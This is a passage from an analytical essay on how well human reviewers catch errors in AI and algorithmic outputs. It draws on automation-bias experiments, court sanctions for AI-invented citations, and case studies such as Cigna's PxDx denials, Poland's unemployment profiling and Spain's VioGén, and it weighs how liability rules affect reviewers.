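- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
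- a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors in the AI-drafted patient messages got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

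Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one doctor in five must have edited the draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer checked the content, and so are the override rates that organisations cite.

The experiment was small, and because it was simulated, the doctors faced no threat of liability. All of them worked from AI drafts, so the experiment does not show how many would have missed the blood clot when writing their own reply. This matters for the developer's liability because, if doctors overlook the clot just as often without AI, the draft did less harm than it appears to have done.

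There is no equally direct evidence for the newest systems. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors that compared AI drafts, including some by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with real replies. This comparison can show how much editing a draft needs, but not how many of its errors a busy doctor would find.

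Doctors were much better at catching errors that contradicted something they already knew. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* examined 50 AI-drafted notes on emergency patients. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who used it removed the false entry, while the least experienced doctor left it in. Six drafts omitted something, but doctors left out the same item 58% of the time when they wrote the notes by hand, so the missing details may not have been essential.

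Review also works well when the machine makes many obvious mistakes. *For the record* reports a study in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room may remember what was said, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. Reviewers have neither of these clues when a well-written reply misses a diagnosis.

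### Radiologists given wrong advice

Automation bias is easiest to measure when researchers control the machine's advice. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on a standard scale for breast scans. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results.

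| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of this gap probably comes from correct suggestions helping the radiologists, so the table does not isolate the harm done by wrong ones. Also, no hospital would knowingly use a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. But the radiologists had the same kind of evidence whether the suggestion was right or wrong, and even the most experienced gave the wrong rating more than half the time when it was wrong.

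Later experiments found that experience gives stronger protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors looked for bulges in the arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When scans had false AI findings, inexperienced readers gave them the lowest rating for suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in both conditions.

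*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested doctors training in radiology. Misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on cancers but had no clear effect on trainees who had completed a placement in breast imaging. The early-stage trainees' errors were partly due to a lack of skill, since they chose the right category for only 44% of cancers even with correct advice.

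A hospital that saves money by having its least experienced staff review AI results is choosing the reviewers most likely to be misled by wrong advice. That is a good reason for the hospital to share liability for the errors they miss.

General warnings may not help reviewers catch many more errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. The RISE Act would protect developers who publish their systems' known limits, but this result suggests that publishing those limits will not always change what reviewers do.

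### Rare errors, short deadlines and seeing the answer first

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they should be in practice. Four of the 18 patient messages were faulty, compared with perhaps one discharge letter in 200. Biro and colleagues suggested that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. If so, reviewers of more reliable systems will catch an even smaller share of errors. But the researchers did not vary the error rate, so they could not test this explanation.

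Some hospitals could use AI to sort cancer screening scans by risk, so that one radiologist's list contains many more cancers than usual. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may then unconsciously change how readily they call a scan suspicious. A hospital could check whether its reviewers still find errors or cancers by mixing known ones into their ordinary work.

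Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between how fast translators worked and how much they improved the drafts. But those translators chose their own pace, and a naturally quick translator may be as careful as a slow one. An agency that makes a slow translator work twice as fast could get a very different result. To measure the effect of a deadline, researchers would have to assign different time limits to similar reviewers.

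Seeing the AI's answer first can change how a reviewer reads the evidence. In the aneurysm study, inexperienced readers became more suspicious of the same scans once the AI had marked them. The study did not test whether recording their own opinion first, as Htin proposes for judges who use risk scores, would have helped them resist the false findings. A translator could do something similar by listing the doses in the English letter before opening the Polish draft. The list would take a minute or two and would also be evidence of a careful check.

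### How many wrong doses reach patients

At the earlier rate of one in 200, a hospital that translates 10,000 letters a year gives its translators 50 drafts that contain a wrong dose.

| Share of wrong drafts that translators catch | Wrong letters that reach patients each year |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2 or 3 |
| 80% | 10 |
| One-third, as in the patient-message experiment | 33 |

A second reviewer who also caught one-third would reduce the 33 letters to 22, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. In practice, careful reviewers often miss the same errors.

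If the developer reduced the error rate to one letter in 2,000, five drafts a year would contain a wrong dose. Even if translators caught only a third of these, about three would reach patients, who would be safer than with the old system and translators who caught 80%. At six minutes a letter, the translators would spend 1,000 hours a year to catch one or two wrong doses, though the hospital could still need them to catch other errors.

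A low catch rate also weakens the economic case for operator liability. In the numerical example based on De Chiara and colleagues' model, a check that exposed 80% of hallucinations was worth 0.52 to a liable operator when the system was 90% reliable. A check that exposed only one-third would be worth about 0.22, barely more than its cost of 0.2. If the system were 92% reliable, that same check would be worth about 0.17, so even a fully liable operator would have no reason to do it.

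The one-third figure should not be applied to every reviewer, because it comes from doctors who mostly had to recognise what a reply had overlooked. A translator can compare a dose with the source text. One who does this for every number should catch nearly all wrong doses, while one who reads only the Polish will catch hardly any. An average catch rate for translators would hide this difference, which is what matters in deciding whether a translator was at fault.

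The court cases about invented citations provide little evidence of how well people find errors when they try, because most of the lawyers had not checked the citations.

Experiments could serve as evidence in court about errors that reviewers try to find but usually miss. A doctor sued for sending the reply about the stomach bug could cite the finding that 15 of 20 doctors missed the same error. Under the *Bolam* test, this might help show that the doctor's review met an accepted standard, though a court might still reject that standard because the child's symptoms were in the message. The same figure would count against a developer that had read the study, because the developer could no longer plausibly say it expected doctors to catch such errors.

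## Whether the threat of liability makes reviewers check more carefully

The doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment risked nothing when they approved faulty messages. In real life, a patient could sue them and a medical board could take away their licences. Supporters of holding signers liable expect this threat to make reviewers more careful, but it can only help with errors that a reviewer would find by looking harder. It might make a translator compare the doses in two letters, but it can't help an official recalculate a fraud-risk score.

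### Experiments with pilots and students

Psychologists have mostly studied people who know they will have to justify their work to someone, which is a milder threat than liability. Much of this research uses a computer simulation of a pilot's job. Participants keep a moving target centred with a joystick, watch several gauges and report their position at certain points on a map. An automated aid prompts them when something needs attention, but it sometimes makes mistakes.

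*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, shows how people behave when nobody holds them accountable. In one experiment, half of the 80 students had an automated aid. The aid failed to mention six of 100 events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students followed it 3.9 times on average, although they knew that the instruments were always right. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82% when it was 94%, but their doubts did not make them check the instruments.

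In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance, and varied which aspect they had to justify. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Accountability for speed or for tracking the target did not reduce errors in this way. An agency that holds its post-editors to deadlines but never asks about accuracy should therefore not expect them to check more carefully.

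Professionals may respond less to being held accountable. In an experiment that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in 1998, holding airline pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), 52 students did a simulated military task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but holding students accountable eliminated the difference.

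### A hiring dashboard with planted errors

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to reviewing modern AI outputs. Its 93 participants, mostly psychology students, had to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated every applicant. For each job, the dashboard overrated two people who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise. Participants could discover these errors by opening the applicants' individual pages.

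One group received only basic instructions. A second group also learned that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third learned that EU data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

The third group felt more responsible than the first, scoring 3.5 against 2.6 on a five-point scale, but did not check more, whereas the group that had heard about errors did. People who checked more, by spending more time on the detailed pages or opening more of them, tended to choose more suitable applicants, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5.

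The experiment had about 30 people in each group, so it could have missed a small benefit from responsibility. Its result seems to conflict with the chest X-ray experiment, in which clinicians followed bad advice despite a warning. This is perhaps because people could look for the error in the hiring dashboard, whereas the clinicians had only the same X-ray. If so, a warning will help a translator who has the source text more than a radiologist who doesn't know where the AI tends to fail.

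### Invented citations, 2023 to 2026

The courts provide evidence about real penalties. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database grew from 712 entries in December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 in November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

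The American figures below come from Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland bar in July, and from Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that counted the lawyers' cases in October.

| American cases in the database | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 11 | 37 | 524 | 668 by late July |
| Cases involving lawyers | 4 | 14 | 207 | 361 by 12 October |
| Monetary sanctions | not given | not given | 97 | 58 by late July |
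| Disciplinary referrals | not given | not given | 59 | 21 by late July |

The Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote in *Fletcher* in February that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The worldwide quarterly count has since fallen, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November. The fall may shrink as Charlotin finds more decisions, but the trend has changed.

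The number of UK cases involving AI-hallucinated or false citations is still rising. Lee, a barrister, had counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by 3 September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 by 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Of the 100, 18% involved lawyers and 64% involved people representing themselves.

### Why the counts do not show whether penalties work

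The count can rise even if lawyers are becoming more careful. Suppose they file 10,000 AI-drafted briefs in one year, 2% contain an invented case, and opponents or judges catch one in ten of these. The database gains 20 entries. The next year, lawyers file 100,000 such briefs, fear of sanctions has halved the error rate to 1%, and opponents or judges use better checking tools to catch half of the faulty briefs. The database gains 500 entries.

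Both AI use and the detection of AI errors increased. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers free tools for checking citations against court records, and Charlotin has also built an automatic checker.

The recent fall is equally weak evidence that penalties work. Charlotin attributes it mainly to better AI models and tools. Courts may also be missing more errors, because AI systems now often misquote real cases instead of inventing them. Calvert (2026) warns in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that such errors are difficult to discover. An opponent who looks up the case will find it, but has to read it to notice the misquotation.

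The useful figure for judging deterrence is the share of AI-assisted filings that contain an invented or misquoted authority, including those nobody caught. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) instead divides about 955 documented American cases of AI hallucinations by roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, which gives one in 42,000. That total includes many cases with no brief that cites authorities, and many in which lawyers wrote the briefs without AI. A court could estimate the share by checking every citation in a random sample of filings every few months and asking the lawyers whether they had used AI. Comparing courts that raised their penalties with similar courts that did not would then help to separate the effect of sanctions from that of better software.

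For now, a rougher comparison can be made between lawyers, who can lose their licences, and people who represent themselves, who have none to lose. If professional penalties worked well, the lawyers' share of cases might have fallen. In Langham's and Vaquill's combined counts, it was about two in five in both 2025 and 2026. This is only weak evidence that the penalties have little effect, because the counts come from different dates and lawyers' use of AI may have grown faster than other people's.

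### The size of the penalties

Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, though these figures include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes another 2026 case that ended with a reminder to "exercise care and diligence", over a dissenting judge's objection.

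Fines of this size give lawyers little financial reason to check. Looking up 23 citations takes about 46 minutes, or $230 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. If one unchecked brief in 50 contains an invented case and someone catches half of these, a lawyer who skips the check has a 1% chance of being caught. Even if being caught always led to a $3,000 fine, the expected fine would be only $30. Being caught would have to cost the lawyer $23,000 to justify the check financially. A suspension, a lost client or a humiliating ruling could easily cost that much, so publicity may deter lawyers more than fines do.

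Courts also reduce penalties for lawyers who admit their mistakes. In both *Fletcher* and *LNU v. Blanche*, the judges wrote that they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had been candid. This leniency encourages lawyers to correct the record quickly, which protects the other side. But it also lowers the penalty that a lawyer can expect for filing an unchecked brief if they plan to apologise when someone notices.

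### Lawyers who repeated the mistake

Some lawyers filed more false material after an opponent or a judge had caught them. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the opening brief cited six cases that did not exist. After the other side pointed this out, the lawyer cited more fake cases, including in a reply where the lawyer admitted "a serious error". The appeal papers contained 23 fake citations. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

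In November 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery penalised a lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* for a false correction to a filing. The court had told him that quotations in the filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but did not penalise the firm.

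These lawyers knew that someone was examining their work, so the threat of detection was very clear. But lawyers who corrected their filings properly would not appear in a second ruling. Finding out how often sanctions fail to change behaviour would require checking the later filings of every sanctioned lawyer.

### Sullivan & Cromwell

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms, had far more than $3,000 to lose when it filed an emergency motion in the cross-border bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings on 9 April 2026. Legal Cheek reported that Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing law firm, found that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist.

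Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, apologised to Chief Judge Martin Glenn on 18 April. He wrote that some of the errors were AI hallucinations and that the firm's lawyers had not followed its "comprehensive policies and training requirements governing the use of AI tools". *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) reports that a second review also failed to catch the errors.

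The incident is evidence that a reputation worth protecting and a written policy do not guarantee that anyone does the check, especially in an emergency motion. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, goes further and treats the incident as conclusive proof that no human review can work. One motion cannot prove that, and the errors were found by human reviewers, Boies Schiller's lawyers. They had a good reason to look, since any mistake would help their client.

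### Auditors who sign their own names

Auditing provides evidence about the effect of a signature itself. Since 2009, the partner in charge of a British company's audit has had to sign the report in their own name as well as the firm's. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared audits before and after this change. Afterwards, companies made fewer unusual accounting adjustments that can disguise poor results, and were less likely to narrowly meet a profit target. Auditors also issued more qualified opinions, which tell investors that something in the accounts is wrong or uncertain, and audit fees rose.

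The rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious. Comparisons with companies abroad can only partly remove this problem.

Since 2017, American audit firms have had to name the partner in charge of each audit on a form separate from the audit report, but the partner does not have to sign the report personally. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li, Stein and Wright (2019) found little evidence that naming partners improved audits. Signing may matter more than being named, or American partners may already have been careful because they faced inspections and lawsuits.

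Even the British result applies best to reviewers with real power, such as audit partners, who can order more tests, bill the client for them and refuse to approve the accounts. Requiring junior benefits officials to sign is less likely to improve their work, because they can do none of these things.

### Defensive reviewing

Reviewers can also protect themselves in ways that do not make outputs more accurate. Suppose a radiologist fears being sued for missing a cancer but not for ordering an unnecessary biopsy. That fear may lead them to order a biopsy when the AI marks a shadow they correctly believe is harmless, and also when the AI finds nothing but they have a slight doubt. They follow the AI in the first case and overrule it in the second, but the patient has an unnecessary procedure both times.

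Which way the threat of liability pushes reviewers depends on which mistakes get them into trouble. An official who is punished for paying a fraudulent claim, but not for refusing an honest one, will accept high fraud-risk scores and distrust low ones.

The threat of liability may lead reviewers to agree with an AI system because others trust it. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers in a simulated advertising meeting, explains that people who must justify a decision may favour the methods their colleagues prefer. In a hospital whose managers have just bought an AI tool, agreeing with it is easier to justify. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people rely more on advisers with high accuracy rates. A developer's claim of 99% accuracy could therefore make an anxious reviewer more likely to agree with the system,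 even in the one case in 100 where it is wrong. Mock-juror studies also suggest that disagreeing with an AI system can affect a doctor's chances in court.

*Higher fees and refusals.* Suppose the expected harm is £40 per letter, as estimated earlier, and the translator is liable for all of it. A translator who caught half of the dangerous errors would need to add £20 to a £20 post-editing fee. One who caught 95% would need to add only £2, plus the cost of the extra time. Liability adds least to the price of reviews that work well. If nobody could check an output properly, liable reviewers would charge much more or refuse to sign, and the deployer would at least learn that the review is worth little.

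Reviewers who expect a lawsuit may write longer explanations without doing more checking. *Justifying the judgment process affects confidence but neither accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) found that having to justify how they made a judgement changed people's confidence but did not make them more accurate. A record is more useful if the reviewer can produce it only by doing the check. For instance, a lawyer could link to the court's own copy of every cited case. The lawyers in *Mata* filed the text of fake decisions, which they could not have linked to in an official database.

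### Liability for the outcome or for skipping a check

A rule could make the translator pay whenever a wrong dose harms a patient, or only if they did not compare every dose with the source. The advantage of the first rule is that it lets the translator choose the best way to prevent harm. They may know that abbreviations are more dangerous than numbers in a particular letter, and a fixed list of checks would not reward them for checking the abbreviations more carefully.

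Some evidence supports judging people by results. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, forecasters accountable for getting the answer right were more accurate than those accountable for how they reasoned, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters soon find out whether they were right. If one letter in 5,000 contains a dose error that would cause a serious injury, a translator who approves 2,000 letters a year without comparing the doses would cause such an injury about once every two and a half years. They could work carelessly for years before anyone was hurt, and might then be unable to pay damages.

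A hospital can discover a skipped check much sooner. If translators had to list the doses from the English letter before opening the Polish draft, the hospital could inspect 20 lists a month and learn within weeks who was skipping them. It could also pay translators for the time the lists take. Translators would know in advance what they had to do, and would not be liable for an error that the check could not have revealed.

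The evidence moderately favours liability for skipping a defined check when the reviewer has something reliable to compare the output with. In the hiring experiment, people checked more when told that the system made errors and that they should look at the underlying information, but not when reminded of their legal responsibility. Most of the lawyers courts penalised had also skipped a simple check. But the hiring experiment did not test liability, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that accountability for accuracy can work too. An experiment that penalised some reviewers for missed errors and others for skipped checks, then counted both missed errors and unnecessary rejections, could change this conclusion.

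Some courts have begun to try rules that require specific checks. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The Ninth Circuit ordered the firm in *LNU* to certify its filings for two years, while the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for all lawyers but decided against it. Lawyers already make a similar promise when they sign under Rule 11, so another certificate may add little unless it comes with links to the cited authorities, or copies of them, as proof that someone looked them up.

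## When human approval is real and when it is a formality

A lawyer can prove that a cited case exists by linking to it, but most reviewers leave no such proof of their work. Outsiders therefore have to judge reviews by how long they took, how often reviewers changed the result and what happened to the people affected. Lawsuits, audits and leaked documents have revealed some of this information for a few large systems.

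### Cigna's bulk denials

The American health insurer Cigna built a system called PxDx to screen claims for routine tests. The software flags a claim if the test is not on Cigna's list of accepted tests for the patient's diagnosis. A medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, then signs the denial. An investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files.

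Cigna called this reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The distinction makes little difference to the patient, because a doctor who does not open the file adds nothing to the result, whether it comes from an algorithm or a simple list.

The savings depended on quick reviews. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. If each claim had needed a $200 review, Cigna would have lost money on the average refusal.

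The doctors had more reason to worry about working slowly than about making mistakes. Cigna sent them monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. According to a later investigation republished by PNHP, an American doctors' group, it also set a four-minute target for each prior authorisation, a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna threatened to dismiss one medical director for working too slowly.

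Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was deficient. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent doctor then read his medical record and decided the test was necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had apparently consulted the records too, so consulting them does not guarantee a proper review. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so few get an independent review.

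Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna about the PxDx system in 2023. A second ProPublica article reports that her letter cited an overturn rate of about 80% for denied prior authorisations. That rate is weak evidence about PxDx denials, which involve different claims and a different process.

Patients have also sued Cigna, which argued that its doctors made the decisions, as its insurance plans required, because they used the system. The judge rejected this argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He held that a plan requiring a medical director's decision does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also doubted that a doctor could oversee anything in 1.2 seconds.

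At that stage the judge had to assume the patients' allegations were true, and even so they won only in part. Evidence from Cigna showed that it had not used PxDx for three of the six. The judge also dismissed all six patients' claims for the unpaid benefits, because they had not identified plan terms entitling them to payment. The surviving claim that Cigna breached its duties to plan members could lead to a court order changing how the company handles insurance claims. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The trial is set for 30 November 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. Unless these cases or an appeal change the result, patients bear the cost of any wrong denial.

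Both lawsuits are against Cigna, not the doctors who signed. So far, then, this dispute does not fit Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the human operator takes the blame.

### Foreclosure affidavits

Reviewers were signing unread documents in bulk before modern AI. In many American states, a lender must go to court to repossess a home, and it usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn written statement. After the housing crash, mortgage companies needed huge numbers of these. Jeffrey Stephan, a GMAC Mortgage employee, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which allows about a minute for each if he did nothing else at work. He admitted that he did not check most of what he was swearing to. The practice became known as robo-signing.

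Many of the borrowers had stopped paying, so an unread affidavit could still be correct. But courts relied on Stephan's oath that he knew the facts, and borrowers with a good defence could lose their homes because of it. In one Maine case, a judge set aside the ruling against a homeowner and made the other side pay her legal costs. The state's highest court later described the affidavit as "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice".

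The companies paid most of the compensation. Five large mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states in 2012. Much of it went towards helping existing borrowers, such as by reducing their debts. People who had already lost their homes shared about $1.5 billion, or roughly $1,480 each. A few individuals faced prosecution. Lorraine Brown, who ran the document company DocX, received a five-year prison sentence in 2013 for a scheme involving more than a million fraudulently signed documents. She had organised the signing, so her sentence is weak evidence of what an ordinary signer risked.

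### Poland's profiles for unemployed people

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a points formula to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Profile II gave access to the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. People in profile III could get almost none of it. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) puts 33% of unemployed people in profile III, 65% in profile II and 2% in profile I.

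A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers into a computer, which recommended a profile. The clerk could choose another, but *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that clerks corrected fewer than 4% of profiles. They had to give reasons only if they changed the recommended profile, so it was easier to accept it.

Job-centre staff may have agreed with the formula for reasons other than trust in it. In an official evaluation, 44% of them called it useless for their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Some staff treated the computer as the real decision-maker, while others treated its result as one part of a broader assessment.

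The correction rate also understated the clerks' influence. Clerks selected the answers to 16 of the 24 questions, and some changed the outcome without overriding anything by choosing answers that would produce the profile they wanted. This could help someone whose circumstances did not fit the form, but it left no record of the clerk's reasons.

Clerks who wanted to check a profile had nothing reliable to check it against. The law required help to match each person's needs, but the ministry had adjusted the formula to produce groups of a chosen size. It first aimed to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, then changed the targets to 70% in profile II and 15% in each of the others. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that the ministry never estimated people's chances of finding work. The ministry also kept the scoring secret until a court ordered its release.

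People placed in profile III by mistake lost access to most programmes and had no right of appeal, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The Polish Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, not an act of parliament, specified which personal data the job centres could use. The government abandoned the system the next year. The ruling did not depend on whether the clerks' approval was real, and it awarded no compensation.

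### Spain's risk scores for domestic violence

Police in Spain have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers 35 questions about the case, and the software rates the risk of another attack. Officers can raise the rating but not lower it. In a 2022 audit, the Spanish organisation Eticas reported that officers kept the software's rating in 95% of cases. In some of those cases, the officer may have thought the rating was too high but been unable to lower it.

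Lobna Hemid reported her husband to the police in Madrid, and software rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later, in January 2022. A 2024 New York Times investigation of her case also cited a judicial review of 98 killings in which 55 of the women had received a low or negligible rating.

These killings do not by themselves show that officers approved ratings without thinking. Killings are rare compared with reports of violence, and so many women receive low ratings that some would be killed even if the ratings were good. The rate of further violence among women with low ratings is more useful. According to interior ministry data in the same article, it is about 14% for women rated low risk and 8% for those rated negligible. Those rates are high enough to justify checking whether officers had information that should have led them to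 raise the rating.

An officer who accepts a low rating can cite the software's rating if the woman is attacked. Raising the rating takes police time, and the officer may never learn whether the extra protection was needed. In 2020, Spain's National Court ordered the interior ministry to pay €180,000 to the family of a woman killed by her husband after the Civil Guard had underestimated her risk. In January 2025 the ministry launched a new version of the software, VioGén 2, and abolished the "negligible" rating. That removes the category in which women were least likely to receive protection, but officers still have to notice when a low rating is wrong.

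### Child-protection calls in Allegheny County

Reviewers made a much larger difference in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate. Since 2016, software has used the family's records to estimate the chance that the county will later remove the child from home, which it gives them as a score from 1 to 20. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that staff disagreed with the score about a third of the time.

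According to the same research, if the county had followed the scores alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to nine points.

A software fault provided a better test of whether staff were catching errors. For a time, the system used some wrong data and displayed wrong scores. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

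The screeners had information that the software did not use. They had heard what the caller alleged, so they might think a high score based on a parent's old records was excessive if the complaint was about a missed school day, or that a score was dangerously low if the caller had seen a serious injury. They could also search the records themselves and discuss a case with a supervisor.

The results do not prove that every disagreement was right. A mixture of good and bad decisions could also narrow the racial gap, and the county learns less about families it does not investigate. Screeners may also feel safer investigating, because they could face public blame if they dismiss a call and a child is then hurt, while the harm from an unnecessary investigation falls on the family.

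### What override rates measure

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. It was about a third in Allegheny County, 5% in Spain and under 4% in Poland. These rates alone are not enough to rank the reviews, because an accurate system needs few changes. If a translation system makes a serious error in one of every 200 letters, a translator who finds every error will override only 0.5% of the letters.

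In this invented example, three offices each review 10,000 yes-or-no decisions.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Decisions that reviewers change | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Errors corrected | 90 | 90 | 200 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 910 | 800 |
| Correct decisions made wrong | 10 | 10 | 1,800 |
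| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 920 | 2,600 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but A's reviewers catch 90% of errors and B's catch 9%. Office C's reviewers override most often, yet its results are the worst. If a manager ordered B's staff to override more often, B's results might become as bad as C's.

To tell the offices apart, someone has to look for errors among the decisions that reviewers approved. An independent person could decide 500 of them again without seeing the first result, and would probably find one error or none at Office A but about 46 at Office B. This would take much less work than reviewing everything twice. The check works only if that person can establish the right answer, which Polish clerks could not have done for a profile.

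A very low override rate is still a good reason to investigate, especially if reviewers spend only seconds on each case. No reviewer can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a review that short is strong evidence that the approval was a formality, even if the override rate is unknown.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European data protection law gives people a reason to challenge nominal review. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, but the person affected usually has a right to human intervention. An organisation that can show real human involvement avoids these limits, so it has an incentive to add a reviewer.

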